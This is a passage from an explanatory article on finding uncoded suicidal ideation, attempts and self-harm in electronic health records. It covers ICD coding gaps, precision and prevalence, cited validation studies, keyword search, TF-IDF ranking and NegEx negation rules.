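# Finding suicide risk in health records that carry no diagnosis code: keyword screening, text classifiers and the precision of their strongest flags

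## What a health record holds and how detection is measured

Clinicians often write in a patient's notes that the patient has thought about suicide, attempted it or self-harmed, but the record has no diagnosis code for any of these. Diagnosis codes come from a standard list that hospitals use for billing, counting and search, so a search by code alone misses these patients. Researchers have built software to find them. Some programs search the notes for keywords. Others use statistical classifiers or language models to analyze whole notes, or look for telling patterns in the coded data. The output is a flag, which marks a patient or a note as a likely case.

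Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, call self-harm the strongest risk factor for suicide, so it makes sense to look for patients who have self-harmed. But detecting self-harm accurately in records is not evidence of preventing suicide, because a flag can correctly identify something a clinician documented years ago without affecting whether the patient later dies by suicide.

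### The parts of a record

*Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (Zhong, Karlson and colleagues, 2018) divides a record into structured and unstructured data. Staff enter structured data by clicking through lists, forms and templates. Unstructured data is free text.

Diagnosis codes are the best-known structured data. They come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. US hospitals use a national version of the tenth edition, ICD-10-CM, and older US records carry codes from the ninth, ICD-9. Two US federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), issue the rules in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026). A provider, meaning a physician or other practitioner legally accountable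 for the diagnosis, documents the visit, and a coder turns that documentation into codes. The coder relies on the provider's statement that a condition exists, and may use other clinicians' documentation for only ten items, such as body mass index, coma scale and the intent behind a firearm injury. A triage nurse's remark that a patient has talked about suicide is not among the ten. A separate group of codes covers a personal history of self-harm, so a past episode and a current one should look different in coded data.

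The problem list is a summary of the patient's most important health problems, which practitioners update during care. The physician Lawrence Weed proposed it as a central part of the record. According to *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, keeping the list complete matters because many automated alerts depend on accurate, coded entries there. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* reports that practitioners disagree about what belongs on the list, major problems go unlisted, and minor or inactive ones accumulate.

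Some clinics also fill in screening forms with yes/no fields for suicidal ideation and suicide attempt. Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues (2022), in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, checked ten patients' forms against their full charts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found perfect agreement. The sample is small, but where such forms exist they are probably the most reliable evidence in the record. Many centres, including Vanderbilt, do not collect them at scale.

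The rest of the record is prose. Vanderbilt's research repository holds more than 200 million clinical notes on 3.4 million patients. These include emergency department notes, progress notes, care plans, consultations and admission histories, written by doctors, nurses and case managers. Some notes are very short. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the notes that triage nurses write when a patient arrives at an Australian emergency department. These averaged 130 characters at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and 277 at a regional hospital 150 km away, and contained a lot of misspellings, abbreviations and slang. Software that extracts information from such text is called natural language processing.

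### Ideation, attempt and self-harm

Suicidal ideation means thinking about, considering or planning suicide. The usual US definition of a suicide attempt comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Self-directed Violence Surveillance* (Crosby, Ortega and Melanson, 2011) defines an attempt as non-fatal, potentially injurious behaviour towards oneself "with any intent to die as a result", whether or not it causes an injury. Self-harm means deliberate self-injury, with or without intent to die, so it includes attempts that cause injury. The CDC's expert panel rejected the phrases "completed suicide", because it implies a desired outcome, and "failed attempt", because it implies an unsuccessful effort.

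These definitions are hard to apply to a chart because an attempt differs from other self-harm in its intent, which no one can observe directly. Crosby and colleagues warn that a person's own view of their intent can change within a few hours, and they provide a class of "undetermined" behaviour for when the evidence is unclear. *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* adds that suicidality runs along a continuum, that crises are often brief, and that stigma leads patients to under-report intent. Short emergency visits make intent even harder to judge.

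Clinicians judge the intent behind an injury. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor* describes how emergency staff in the Australian state of Victoria record the most likely intent, with self-harm of indeterminable suicidal intent as one option. Researchers who read charts rely on those judgments. Bejan and colleagues had their reviewers side with the clinician when a Vanderbilt patient denied an attempt that the clinician had documented. That rule is defensible, but it means that a "true case" in such a study is sometimes a clinician's opinion of a patient's state of mind.

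Diagnosis codes often do not show whether self-harm was suicidal. *Self Harm v1* (Imm, Perez and colleagues, 2026) revised a search that US health departments run on emergency department data. It dropped the search's old label, "suicide attempt", because most of the ICD-10-CM codes in the search do not distinguish suicidal from non-suicidal intent. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, a cohort study of young people, had the same problem with national register data and used severity as a proxy for intent, judged partly by whether the patient had needed hospital admission.

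Research teams also define cases differently. In Boston, Zhong and colleagues counted ideation, preparatory acts and attempts together as "suicidal behavior". In Melbourne, Rozova and colleagues trained their system to find only self-harm and put notes about ideation among the negatives. Of that system's 227 wrong flags in the test data, 53 were on notes that annotators had labelled as ideation.

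Human readers also disagree. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The Vanderbilt reviewers reached 0.72 for ideation and 0.80 for attempts, and the Melbourne annotators reached 0.91 for self-harm. The two sites used different records and rules, so their figures are only loosely comparable. Software is graded against readers' judgments, so its measured accuracy can't be much higher than theirs.

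### A past history, a new episode or a future one

Suppose a note records that a woman attempted suicide at 14, and she is now an adult at a routine appointment. Whether it is correct to flag her depends on what the system is for.

The flag is correct if the task is to find a history documented at any time. Bejan and colleagues took this approach, with reviewers reading the entire record and labelling the patient a case if the notes held any evidence of suicidal intent. This suits genetic research or assembling a study group, where lifetime history matters.

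A flag on a note that records only past self-harm is wrong if the task is to find new episodes. Rozova and colleagues counted a triage note as positive only when the visit followed a current episode, and their annotators marked a history alone as negative. Their system struggled with this distinction. It gave a 0.99 probability of self-harm to a note about a patient with a long psychiatric history and no new injury, who had returned the day after a hospital discharge. The annotators had marked the note negative. Kormilitzin and colleagues, using mental health records from Oxford, used separate labels for self-harm within 90 days of the note, earlier self-harm, and self-harm at an unknown time, as when a clinician writes only that the patient has self-harmed before. Coded data have the same difficulty, since researchers have no established method for telling a second episode from continued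 treatment of an earlier one.

In the third task, prediction, an old attempt is evidence about something that has not happened yet, rather than a right or wrong answer. Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, tested both detection and prediction at one Florida health system. For detection, their models used notes from within 24 hours of a patient's first coded attempt or self-harm. For prediction, they used notes from 30 to 180 days before it. Only 593 of the 1,883 patients with such a code had any notes in that earlier window, so the models had nothing to use for predicting the other two thirds.

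### Precision, recall, specificity and prevalence

To grade a system, trained people read the charts and decide who is truly a case. Comparing their decisions with the flags gives three measures:

- Recall (or sensitivity) is the share of true cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision (or positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct.

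Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of the group who truly are cases. Take any group of patients. The correctly flagged ones make up recall × prevalence of the whole group. The wrongly flagged ones make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

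In a made-up example, a system with 90% recall and 95% specificity is run on three groups of 10,000 patients that differ only in prevalence.

| Prevalence | True cases | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,600 | 4,140 | 270 | 94% |
| 6% | 600 | 540 | 470 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The system is equally good in each row. In the last row it still finds nine of the ten cases, but a clinician would have to open more than 500 charts to reach them.

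Small differences in specificity can greatly affect precision when cases are rare. Rozova and colleagues report a specificity of 1.0 and a precision of 0.79 for the Royal Melbourne notes, about 1.4% of which described current self-harm. A specificity of exactly 1.0 would mean no false flags, but the reported figure is rounded. There were 227 false flags among nearly 79,000 notes without self-harm, which puts specificity at about 99.7%. These false flags made up about one in five of all flags.

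A study's precision therefore applies to a clinic only if the prevalence is similar, and researchers often set the prevalence in their own samples. Bunnell and colleagues matched two controls to each case. Their simplest model, a word-counting method called naive Bayes, had recall of 0.932, specificity of 0.874 and precision of 0.80 on a test set in which 35% of patients were cases. With the same recall and specificity at Melbourne's prevalence of 1.4%, precision would be about 10%. Kormilitzin and colleagues give a similar caution about their own sample, which they drew from notes that a smaller language model had flagged as likely to mention self-harm. In that enriched sample, their main model had precision and recall of 0.92 for the presence of self-harm. For recent episodes, precision was 0.84 and recall was 0.75, but these figures are rough because only 51 test notes recorded recent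 episodes.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on the cases nobody flagged. The Vanderbilt team reviewed only the 200 highest-ranked patients for each outcome. This measures precision at that point in the list (precision at K, where K is the number read), but not how many cases were missed further down. Zhong and colleagues read the charts of 100 women who had neither a relevant code nor a relevant term in their notes, and found no cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 125 of the 4,162 women in that group.

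The precision a system needs depends on its use. A statewide count of cases only needs precision and recall to be about equal, because wrong flags then offset missed cases and the total is about right. Rozova and colleagues tuned their system for that purpose and say that clinical use would need near-perfect performance.

### What a ranking measure leaves out

Most systems give each patient a score, and someone then chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. To judge the scores without picking a threshold, researchers commonly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

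The AUROC compares one case with one non-case at a time, so unlike precision, it does not depend on how many non-cases there are. If the AUROC is 0.99 and a group of 10,000 patients contains ten cases, then on average 1% of the 9,990 non-cases, or about 100 people, still rank above any given case. The Melbourne system had an AUROC of 0.99 at both hospitals, but its precision was 0.79 in the original test data and 0.71 at the regional hospital. For rare outcomes, the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative because it depends on prevalence. It fell from 0.84 to 0.78 between the same two datasets.

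The AUROC is still useful for comparing tasks on similar data. In the Florida study, the best models scored 0.99 when they read notes from around the time of the event and 0.81 to 0.82 when they read notes from one to six months before. The 0.99 may slightly overstate the models' ability to detect risk, because the most common note type was the emergency department note for cases and the progress note for controls, so a model could score well partly by recognising an emergency. The lower scores are more sobering for anyone who hopes to act ahead of time. With ten cases among 10,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.82 means that, on average, about 1,800 non-cases rank above each case.

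## Why suicidal thoughts and attempts often carry no code

A search by diagnosis code can miss a patient because a clinician recorded suicidal thoughts or an attempt in the notes but nobody coded it. Software that reads notes can help find these patients. It can't help when the record doesn't mention suicidal thoughts or attempts at all, because the patient never told a clinician, never saw one, or had no suicidal thoughts at the last visit.

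*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (2026) covered 1.3 million patients of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US government's health system for military veterans, over about twenty years. Only 24,625 of them (1.85%) had a code for self-harm or a history of it, and the study estimates that codes capture about a quarter of the self-harm documented in the records. It lists many reasons for the missing codes but does not measure how much each contributes, so the list is informed opinion more than a finding.

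### How a documented history goes uncoded

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with an injury, the coder has to classify it as an accident, self-harm, an assault or undetermined. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) require the coder to record an accident if the chart doesn't state the intent. The coder can use the "undetermined" codes only when the clinician has written that the intent cannot be determined. So if a clinician suspects self-harm but writes nothing about intent, the coded record will show an accident.

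In ICD-9, an injury and its cause had separate codes, and only the cause code, called an E-code, showed whether the patient had meant to do it, so the intent was easily lost. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care*, a plan for an alert system, therefore treats certain ICD-9 injuries without an E-code as only possibly related to self-harm. ICD-10-CM includes intent in its poisoning codes, but recording it for many other injuries still requires a separate external-cause code. No national rule requires hospitals to report those codes, though a state or an insurer may.

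These codes are often missing. Simon, Coleman and colleagues (2016), in *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, report that in 2010 four US health systems recorded no cause for 11% to 26% of emergency and hospital visits for injury or poisoning. Most of those visits were presumably for ordinary accidents. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the Number of Self-Harm Events Not Identified by Encounter Diagnoses*, checked this by having a blinded panel judge whether the notes on each injury or poisoning described self-harm. The patients came from a trial of outreach to prevent suicide attempts, so they were already at high risk.

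| How the event was coded | Records available | Clear enough to judge | Share of clear records showing self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined intent | 60 | 46 | 19% |
| Accident | 173 | 152 | 6% |
| No intent coded | 288 | 275 | 15% |

Adding every misclassified event would have raised the number of self-harm events by only about 10%. Coding events as accidents by default therefore misses some cases, but not many, at least in these health systems.

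The 10% shortfall is much smaller than the estimate that codes miss three quarters of documented self-harm because the two studies counted different things. The 2020 study looked for injuries that a clinician treated and a coder then put in the wrong category. The veterans study counted any self-harm mentioned anywhere in the record, at any time, including episodes that never led to an injury visit. Most of the missing history is probably lost in ways other than the miscoding of treated injuries.

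Suicidal thoughts involve no injury, and ICD-10-CM puts their code in its chapter of symptoms. Under the CDC rules, a symptom cannot be the principal diagnosis once the clinician has established a related, definite one, so a patient admitted with major depression and suicidal thoughts will have depression as the principal diagnosis. The coder may add suicidal ideation as a further diagnosis if it affected the patient's care, for example by requiring an evaluation or closer monitoring, as it nearly always would. But adding it is an extra step, and the record still looks complete if the coder skips it.

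Old attempts are even more likely to go uncoded. The coding rules for hospital stays exclude diagnoses that "relate to an earlier episode" and have no bearing on the current one. If a woman who attempted suicide at 14 comes in for knee surgery thirty years later, her admission note may well mention the attempt, but a coder who leaves it out is following the rules.

Some attempts carry no code because they happened before the patient joined the health system. Reviewers who read the charts of veterans without a code found several whose self-harm appeared only in the narrative notes, typically a suicide attempt from before enrolment. The VHA had never treated the episode, so coders had no visit to attach a code to. A clinician could still have entered a code for a personal history of self-harm, but would have had to think of it, probably during an appointment about something else.

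Even when someone enters a code for self-harm, it tends not to reach the patient's problem list. Of 24,625 veterans with coded self-harm, only 5,556 (22.6%) ever had self-harm or a history of it listed there. For the rest, the code is recorded only under one visit, possibly many years ago, where a clinician opening the chart today is unlikely to see it.

Money may also play a part. Hospitals that bill for each service have a reason to code thoroughly. The VHA instead receives federal funding for each enrolled patient, and *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* suggests that this weakens the incentive. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the VHA with a system that bills by service. Payment is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. *The iceberg model of suicidal ideation and behaviour in Danish adolescents* describes the same under-recording in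 Danish hospitals. To compensate, researchers there add "probable" attempts, inferred from combinations such as a psychiatric diagnosis with certain injuries.

VHA staff also report suicidal behaviour and overdoses in a standard national note template, the Suicide Behavior and Overdose Report, and the VHA relies heavily on these templates to monitor suicide risk. A veteran with no self-harm code may therefore be well known to the local suicide prevention team, and the same may be true of patients in other health systems that use a similar form.

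Stigma and worries about confidentiality also discourage patients from speaking about suicidal thoughts or attempts and make clinicians hesitant about what to put in a permanent record. Clinicians find the official vocabulary for self-directed violence confusing, and neither the VHA nor other US health systems require standard training in it. Coding depends on local habit, the clinician's comfort with the subject and the time left in the appointment.

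### How accurate the codes are

Researchers test diagnosis codes by comparing them with charts, and the recall they find is poor and varies widely. *A systematic review of validated methods for identifying suicide or suicidal ideation* (Walkup, Townsend and colleagues, 2012), conducted for a Food and Drug Administration drug safety programme, found only six US and Canadian studies with enough detail to judge the ICD-9 codes for intentional self-injury. Recall ranged from 13.8% to 65% and precision from 4% to 100%. The studies differed so much in setting and method that the reviewers declined to recommend any set of codes, though two studies in prepaid medical plans found good agreement between codes and charts. A later review, *A systematic review of validated suicide outcome classification in observational studies*, put the recall of these codes for suicide attempts lower, at 2% to 19%,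 with precision of 83% to 100%.

Veterans' records are at the low end for coding of suicide attempts. *Validation of key behaviourally based mental health diagnoses in administrative data* compared VHA codes with chart notes in three groups: 368 patients who had died by suicide, 362 controls, and 571 patients starting an antidepressant. Recall for suicide attempts was highest among those who had died, at 17%. Codes and notes agreed for 99.2% of the controls, but attempts were so rare in that group that a system flagging nobody would also have agreed with the notes almost every time. Percentage agreement is close to useless for a rare event, and any study that leads with it warrants caution.

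Precision is usually better, though it varies by site. An earlier Vanderbilt study of 5,543 charts found that ICD-9 codes for suicide attempt were right only 58.63% of the time. Bejan and colleagues later checked ICD-10-CM codes there, using 200 randomly chosen patients for each outcome, and found precision of 85% for attempts and 96% for ideation. More ICD-10-CM codes include intent, which may explain some of the improvement.

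But ICD-9 codes did well elsewhere. The 2016 study by Simon and colleagues cites a review of 200 full records in which ICD-9 codes had a precision of 100% for definite self-inflicted injury and 80% for possible self-inflicted injury. A likely reason for the gap with Vanderbilt is that the health systems in that review routinely recorded causes of injury. A looser standard does not explain the gap, because the clinicians in the review also looked for documented suicidal intent. In US emergency departments, *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* put the precision of ICD-10-CM self-harm codes at 90% or more. That test was easier because it required only a physician's diagnosis of intentional self-harm, not suicidal intent.

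So a code is usually right when present, but its absence is weak evidence that a patient has not had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. In the Vanderbilt search, software retrieved every patient whose notes contained terms for suicidal ideation, and only 12.9% of these 187,047 people had a relevant code. Among the 52,738 people retrieved for suicide attempt, 23.5% did.

The search behind the 12.9% also picked up notes that patients denied suicidal thoughts, so the figure does not mean that coders missed 87% of cases. Only about half of the ideation group had at least one mention that was not negated. If every coded patient was in that half, about 26% of it would have a code, and the same calculation for attempts gives about 25%. Both are close to the estimate for veterans, but nobody read all these charts, and some of the remaining mentions will also be false positives.

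Other short fields in the record can make up for some of what the codes miss. *Which Chart Elements Accurately Identify Emergency Department Visits for Suicidal Ideation* (2019) compared a full reading of 3,776 adult charts from eight US emergency departments with three items: the ICD-9 codes, the patient's free-text presenting complaint and the physician's free-text discharge diagnosis. Together, the three items had a recall of 85%, a specificity of 96% and a precision of 92%.

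That precision would probably be lower in an ordinary department. The figures imply that about 35% of the charts were for suicide-related visits. If only 5% were, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 53%.

Codes also miss some cases in children's records. In *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, which covered 600 visits, ICD-10-CM codes found 73% of the visits involving suicidal ideation and 79% of those involving an attempt. Adding the chief complaint raised these to 82% and 83%. The codes were much worse at distinguishing ideation from attempts. Of the 203 visits they identified, 105 involved ideation and only 42 an attempt, so treating every coded visit as an attempt would be wrong about four times in five.

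Codes can also count one event twice. *Do health records data accurately identify repeat self-harm after emergency department visits?* examined coded data in which 34.9% of patients appeared to self-harm again within a week of an emergency visit for self-harm. The clinical notes showed that most of these codes referred to the original episode. Only 3% of codes entered the next day represented new self-harm, compared with all of those entered more than a week later. ICD-10-CM has a character that separates a first visit for an injury from follow-up care, but staff often filled it in wrongly.

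### When nothing is documented

One dataset from Utah shows both gaps. In *Absence of nonfatal suicidal behavior preceding suicide death*, Coon, Shabalin and colleagues (2024) studied 4,000 people who had died by suicide and had records in the University of Utah's health system, along with about 26,000 controls of the same sex and birth year. They looked for earlier suicidal thoughts or behaviour, first in the diagnosis codes and then in the notes, using software. They excluded the last week before each death so that the final event would not count as a warning.

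| | People who died by suicide | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,000 | 26,191 |
| Suicidality in codes | 1,669 | 1,686 |
| Suicidality in notes only | 584 | 1,689 |
| None found | 1,747 | 22,816 |

Among people who died by suicide, using software to read the notes raised the share with known earlier suicidality from 42% to 56%. Among controls, it doubled the number. Codes had therefore captured about three quarters of the documented histories of people who later died by suicide, but only half of those of controls. Perhaps coders are more careful with more serious histories, or perhaps the people who died had more visits at which someone could enter a code. The software also makes mistakes, although a pilot check put its precision at about 94%.

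That leaves 1,747 people, or 44% of the deaths, with no sign of suicidality in either place. Some of them may belong to the first gap, because the university is one of two large health care providers in the state and its notes might not mention an attempt that the other one treated. But as a group, they were older than the people with a recorded history and had fewer diagnoses of every kind, especially mental health diagnoses. They may have kept suicidal thoughts private or had little access to mental health care, or many of them may have had no long history of suicidal thoughts to find.

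Coon, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Genetic Liabilities to Neuropsychiatric Conditions in Suicide Deaths With No Prior Suicidality*. They used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a condition. If the people with no recorded suicidality were just like those with it, only undiagnosed, the two groups' scores should be about the same.

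The 1,337 people without earlier suicidality scored roughly a tenth of a standard deviation lower for major depression, anxiety and neuroticism than the 1,432 with it. Their neuroticism scores were indistinguishable from those of the general population. They were 83% male, compared with 68% of those with earlier suicidality, and were on average about six years older at death.

This is weak evidence that missed diagnoses are not the only explanation, because the differences were small and polygenic scores explained less than 1% of the variation between people. For major depression, the people with no recorded suicidality still scored above the general population. Clinicians could not use these results to identify which patients are hiding suicidal thoughts.

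Some suicidal people never see a clinician. *Joel Stoddard, MD, discusses 5 profiles among youth suicide deaths*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, describes an analysis of ten years of US mortality data by researchers at Children's Hospital Colorado. The analysis found that nearly half of the young people who died by suicide had no documented clinical contact or previously known risk.

Asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts helps identify those at risk, but misses many of them. Many US clinics use the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), a nine-question depression form whose last question asks how often, in the past two weeks, the patient has thought about self-harm or about being better off dead. Simon and colleagues (2016) followed 509,945 adult outpatients who had filled in the form about 1.2 million times in total. Over two years, about 0.5% of those who answered "not at all" went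 on to attempt suicide, against 3.5% of those who answered "nearly every day". Yet of the 1,145 attempts within 30 days of a questionnaire, 39% followed an answer of "not at all", as did 36% of the 78 suicide deaths.

Among veterans the proportion was higher. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* followed 391,492 VHA patients. Of the 310 who died by suicide, 71.6% had answered "not at all" on their latest form. Part of the difference is due to the length of follow-up, which was up to two years. Among the 31 who died within 30 days, 19 (61%) had answered "not at all".

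The rest depends largely on who filled in the form. Most of these veterans were at routine primary care visits, and 88% of them answered "not at all", whereas more than half of the questionnaires in the 2016 study came from people with recent mental health care. The suicide rate among veterans who answered "nearly every day" was about four times the rate among those who answered "not at all", but the "not at all" group was nearly forty times larger, so it was bound to account for most of the deaths.

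A patient who answers "not at all" may be telling the truth, since suicidal thoughts can begin after the appointment and the question covers only two weeks. But some patients conceal their thoughts. In an earlier study of how veterans see suicide screening, some who had denied suicidal thoughts said they did so out of shame. Others felt the thoughts were too private to share with a stranger, or worried about what would happen if they spoke up.

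In either case, the record now contains a denial. Software that reads it correctly will label the patient as reporting no suicidal thoughts, and a chart reviewer will agree, so the result would count as correct in any test of detection.

Concealment is hard to study because researchers rarely know what the patient left out. In *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025) observed some of it at a large urban children's hospital in the US. Staff there ask every patient aged 10 or over, in the emergency department and again on admission to a ward, "Have you ever tried to kill yourself?" A patient who truthfully answers "yes" can never later truthfully answer "no", so the team looked for patients whose answer had changed.

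Children who had once answered yes denied it in 140 of about 500 later screenings. The researchers read the charts and found that in 26 of these cases the first answer had been wrong, for instance because the child had planned an attempt but not made one, or had misunderstood the question. In another 40, staff carried out a psychiatric assessment anyway, often because they knew the child's history or saw other warning signs. In the remaining 74, the denial meant that nobody assessed the child's risk at that visit.

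The presenting complaint was medical in 93% of those 74 visits, compared with 62% of the visits at which the same children had disclosed an attempt. Nearly half of the 74 children had no documented risk assessment at the visit where they first disclosed. Ros and colleagues could not show why they changed their answers, and the children's reasons may not appear in any chart.

The earlier "yes" was still in these children's records. Under the hospital's procedure, an old positive answer did not prompt a new assessment, but a program that searched past notes and forms could have shown it to the nurse asking the question again. A better text search would not help with a child who has always answered "no", because there is no earlier "yes" to find.

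## Keyword screening and the rules that read context

The most direct way to find uncoded patients is to search their notes for words about suicide. Matching words is easy for a computer, but distinguishing a patient who has had suicidal thoughts from one who denied having them is much harder, because both notes contain the same words. Most keyword systems therefore add context rules intended to identify whether a mention is a denial, a past event or a statement about someone else.

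### Choosing the search terms

A search for "suicid*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, matches "suicide", "suicidal" and "suicidality", along with any misspelling that gets the first six letters right. It misses notes that use only other terms, such as "SI", which clinicians often write for suicidal ideation. The chart reviewers in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomised trial, recorded wording such as "denied SI".

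A longer keyword list catches more cases but also brings in more irrelevant notes. In *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018) used a short list for ideation and a longer one for attempts at a large mental health provider in south London. For ideation, they searched only for sentences containing both "suicid*" and "ideat*", reasoning that "suicidal ideation" is standard clinical vocabulary. Clinicians describe attempts in many more ways, so the team compiled the longer list from the research literature, 150 documents about patients with a recorded attempt, and clinicians' suggestions.

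Francis, Fonseca de Freitas and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of suicidality in people with depression over a 10-year period*, ran the short rule on the records of 26,412 patients with depression at the same provider, and it flagged 9,547 of them (36%). They warn that the rule does not count a phrase such as "planning to end life", or a recorded suicide attempt, as ideation.

At Vanderbilt, Bejan and colleagues took their terms from the notes. They started with two seed words, "suicide" and "suicidal", and trained a program called word2vec on 10 million randomly chosen notes. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers (100 in this case) and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar lists. The team then took the words whose lists were closest to those of the seeds, used them as new seeds, and repeated the process. This turned up "ideation",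 "self-harm", "mutilation" and "thoughts".

Words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings. Clinicians often write "homicidal" next to "suicidal", for example, so word2vec would probably rate the two as similar. A person still has to review the candidate terms, and the Vanderbilt team wrote the final queries by hand. They added "thinking" and "wanting" to catch ideation ("wanting to end his life"), and "attempted" and "tried" to catch attempts ("tried to take her own life").

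### Ranking patients by their words

The Vanderbilt queries matched 187,047 patients for ideation and 52,738 for attempts, far too many to review by hand. To put the likeliest cases first, the team joined all of a patient's notes into one long document and weighted each query term with a standard formula from search engines, called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight of a term for a patient = tf × log(N / df)

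Here tf is the number of times the term occurs in the patient's notes, df is the number of patients whose notes contain it, and N is the total number of patients, about 3.4 million at Vanderbilt.

The formula gives a phrase more weight the more often it appears in a patient's notes and the fewer patients it appears for. Suppose one phrase appears in the notes of 340,000 patients (one in ten) and another in the notes of 3,400 (one in a thousand). With natural logarithms, each use of the common phrase adds 2.3 to a patient's weight and each use of the rare one adds 6.9, so one use of the rare phrase counts as much as three of the common one. The system then compares the patient's weights with those of the query, correcting for their overall size so that a long record does not score higher just because it is long.

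It is sensible to score patients higher when relevant terms recur, because the notes of a patient treated through several suicidal crises will be full of them. Patients with diagnosis codes were concentrated near the top of the Vanderbilt lists. In the ideation list, 36.9% of the top quarter had a relevant code, compared with 9% of the second quarter. For attempts, the figures were 53.7% and 21.4%. Reviewers also confirmed almost all of the 200 highest-ranked patients for each outcome.

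But TF-IDF counts words regardless of what the sentence means. A patient who answers "no" to a screening question at every visit for ten years will also have a lot of mentions.

A keyword system at Massachusetts General Hospital avoided this problem by counting each term only once per patient. *Optimizing the Use of Electronic Health Records to Identify High-Risk Psychosocial Determinants* (Oreskovic, Maniates and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which looked for patients whose social and psychiatric problems called for extra support. It searched each record for 22 terms and flagged patients with nine or more of them. Repeated depression screens, or one old event copied from note to note, did not raise a patient's count. In a small test, the system had a precision of 80% and a recall of 98%. This method would probably work less well for suicidal ideation, because most of the terms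 are variants of one idea and a true case may have only one of them.

### What a matching word can mean

Denials are the largest source of wrong matches for ideation. Half of the patients on the Vanderbilt ideation list (93,357) had only negated mentions, compared with 5% on the attempt list (2,630).

Bejan and colleagues say the difference arises because clinicians write about ideation and attempts for different reasons. Staff mostly mention ideation when they screen for it, and most patients say no. Staff ask about past attempts less often, and usually write about one while treating the patient for the attempt itself or for a related problem, such as severe depression.

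Wrong matches also have causes other than denial. Most of the examples below come from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed their software's mistakes in the notes of pregnant women in Boston, but the printed question comes from the London records.

| Kind of mention | Example | Why a flag may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "suicidal behavior: denied" | The patient reported none |
| Form text | "Have you ever attempted suicide?" | The question is on everyone's form |
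| Another person | "mom attempted suicide" | The attempt was a relative's |
| Past event | "patient attempted suicide when she was 14" | Wrong only if the search is for current episodes |
| Hypothetical | A plan to change a drug if suicidal thoughts appear | Nothing has happened |
| Ambiguous abbreviation | "SI" | It can also mean the sacroiliac joint |

Form text can cause many false flags because a single template can put the same words in thousands of records. When Fernandes and colleagues first tried their suicide attempt classifier on 100 mentions, it found nearly all the true attempts, but a third of its flags were wrong. Many of the wrong flags were headings such as "Past suicide attempts", so they added a filter for standard headings and questions.

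Oreskovic and colleagues had the same problem with "depression", which matched every screening questionnaire, including those of patients who reported no depression. "AA" usually meant Alcoholics Anonymous, but sometimes meant "amino acid" or "African American". "Arrested" also flagged a patient whose son had been arrested.

### Rules for negation, time and person

The best-known negation rule is NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, developed at the University of Pittsburgh. It handles one sentence at a time:

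1. The software strips out the punctuation and marks the medical terms in the sentence.
2. It sets aside phrases that look like negations but aren't, such as "gram negative" or "not certain if".
3. It searches for a real negation phrase, such as "no", "denies" or "without". If a medical term follows with no more than five words in between, it labels that term as negated.
4. A few phrases also work backwards, on a term that comes before them. The published list had only two of these, "declined" and "unlikely".

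The five-word limit is meant to stop a negation from spreading too far, but it doesn't always work. In "no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", only four words separate "no" from the fast heartbeat, so the rule would wrongly negate the heartbeat too. An older rule at Pittsburgh negated everything up to the end of the sentence. Chapman and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 sentences from intensive-care discharge summaries, with three physicians judging whether each finding was absent. Of the findings NegEx marked as negated, 84.5% were correct, against 68.4% for the older rule. NegEx caught 77.8% of the findings that the physicians judged absent, while the older rule caught 88.3%.

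In a search for suicidal patients, a rule that misses a negation falsely flags someone who denied suicidal thoughts, while a rule that applies a negation wrongly hides a true case. NegEx missed more than a fifth of the negations in its own test, partly because physicians often list many denied symptoms in one sentence. In "denies low mood, anxiety, panic, insomnia, hallucinations or suicidal ideation", the last item is too far from "denies" for the rule to reach it. Mental health notes contain many sentences like that.

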